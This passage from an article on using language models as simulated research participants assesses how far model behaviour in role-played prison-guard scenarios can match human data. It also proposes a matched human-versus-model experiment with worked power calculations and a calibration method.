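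The models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and a current one would probably detect the mosquito. The 2026 results suggest that other problems have persisted in newer models. On one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of the differences between people, less than GPT-4.1's 4.4 per cent. Training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers widened the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but made it worse at predicting individuals' answers to particular questions.

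In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the persona information accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in people's answers, compared with 70 per cent in Gemini's and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. A strong link between authoritarianism scores and harshness in Westover's guards may therefore reflect how literally models take their personas, and the link could be much weaker in people.

Hullman and colleagues describe the most far-reaching proposal for using models in place of human participants. Once models have matched people in one setting, researchers could use them where human experiments are impossible, for instance to run the Stanford prison experiment at new levels of ethical risk. This would work only if the model had not been trained on the scenarios being tested and its errors did not depend on whatever the researcher is comparing. The first condition does not hold for the Stanford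 experiment.

Violations of the second condition are easy to miss. Suppose people average 4.0 as guards and 3.0 as supervisors, while a model averages 4.5 and 2.5. The model's overall average matches the human average of 3.5, but its role effect is 2 points instead of 1. Researchers can detect this error only if they have human data from both roles, in which case they have less need for the model.

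### Which matches the human prison studies allow

A researcher can claim that a model matches people at five levels, listed here roughly from weak to strong:

| Level | What a match would look like | What the human prison studies offer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Guards insult and threaten more than prisoners do | A clear result from coached guards |
| Size | The role adds about as many points, on one scale | No shared scale and no neutral role |
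| Spread | Most guards are mild and a few are cruel | A rough count among eleven guards |
| Course over time | Harshness rises at a similar rate | Four line-ups |
| Response to changes | The same changes make guards harsher or milder | The direction of one or two responses |

Researchers can already check whether effects in models go in the same direction as effects in people, but a match is weak evidence that models reproduce the human effect, because models so often produce effects whether or not people do. Researchers can't compare the sizes of the effects until someone scores people and models on the same scale.

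The variation among the Stanford guards provides only a loose check on whether models reproduce the human spread of behaviour. About four of the eleven guards were very harsh, and even if the guards had acted independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share would run from 11 to 69 per cent. Model studies in which 15 per cent and 65 per cent of coached guards were cruel would both fit. Even in ordinary surveys, model answers have often varied less than human ones. The median ratio of model to human standard deviation was between 0.49 and 0.63 in three of Ahn and colleagues' datasets and 0.99 in the fourth.

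There is little reason to assume that models would reproduce how human effects change over time. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) followed simulated people from day to day. In 72.6 per cent of the relationships tested, daily events moved their states in the direction that the human literature predicts, but the correlations were weaker than in people, in both large and small models.

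Matching how people respond to changes in an experiment is in principle the most demanding level of comparison, because a model that had only memorised one experiment's outcome would not reproduce people's reactions to a variation on it. The human prison studies are a poor test of this, however, because their clearest result is the effect of authoritarian instructions, which any model trained to follow instructions will match.

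The existing human record therefore supports a claim about direction and little else. Anything stronger needs new human data.

### A matched experiment

Researchers can collect human data for this comparison without another simulated prison by asking people to read a scene and write what they would say and do, just as a model does. This method can't show how someone would treat a real prisoner after six days of night shifts, but it gives people and models the same task, with no prisoner present.

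The experimenter randomly assigns participants to be a prison guard or a hostel supervisor, with a neutral or a tough briefing. Each participant reads the same short series of scenes, writes a reply of up to 40 words and chooses a penalty from a list whose first option is "no penalty". The models get the same text, with no sample answers and no added instruction to stay in character. Participants and models both see several wordings of the text, and the scenes are new, so no model can have trained on them. The experimenter puts participants who give up, or who write that they would resign, in the same categories as the models' refusals.

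Cui and colleagues adapted the prompts for about a third of their studies after finding in trials that models had missed something important. That is reasonable in a pilot study, but here it would mean adjusting the prompts until the model results matched the human ones. Experimenters should base any prompt changes on practice scenes, then discard those scenes.

The coders score all the replies in one shuffled pile, with spelling corrected, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one. Lin adds that a scale must work the same way for both groups before anyone compares their averages. For example, if coders tend to score long replies as harsher and models write longer ones, the same conduct will get different scores. The word limit reduces this risk, and the penalty list provides a measure that does not depend on style.

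Before collecting any data, the researchers write down what would count as a match at each level: for instance, role effects within half a point of each other, an SD ratio between 0.7 and 1.4, and a rise under the tough briefing on both sides. They should fix the number of participants then too, because showing that two effects agree takes far more people than showing that they differ. With a human SD of 2.0 and enough runs to pin down the model's effect, the number of people needed in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of success is

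to detect a difference of 1 point: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.0² / 1² ≈ 63

to show agreement within half a point: 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2.0² / 0.5² ≈ 274

The second figure is based on the assumption that the two effects are equal. Finding no significant difference with 63 people per condition does not show that models behave like people.

Matched data would also make models more useful for estimating role effects in scenes that no person has read, through a method that Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. Suppose the model's role effect is 1.8 points over 200 scenes, and that on a random 20 of them the effect is 1.9 in the model and 1.1 in people. The model overstates the effect by 0.8 on those 20 scenes, so the corrected estimate for all 200 is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. The correction is valid even if the model is badly biased, but its precision depends on how many people answered the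 20 scenes and how consistent the model's errors are across scenes.
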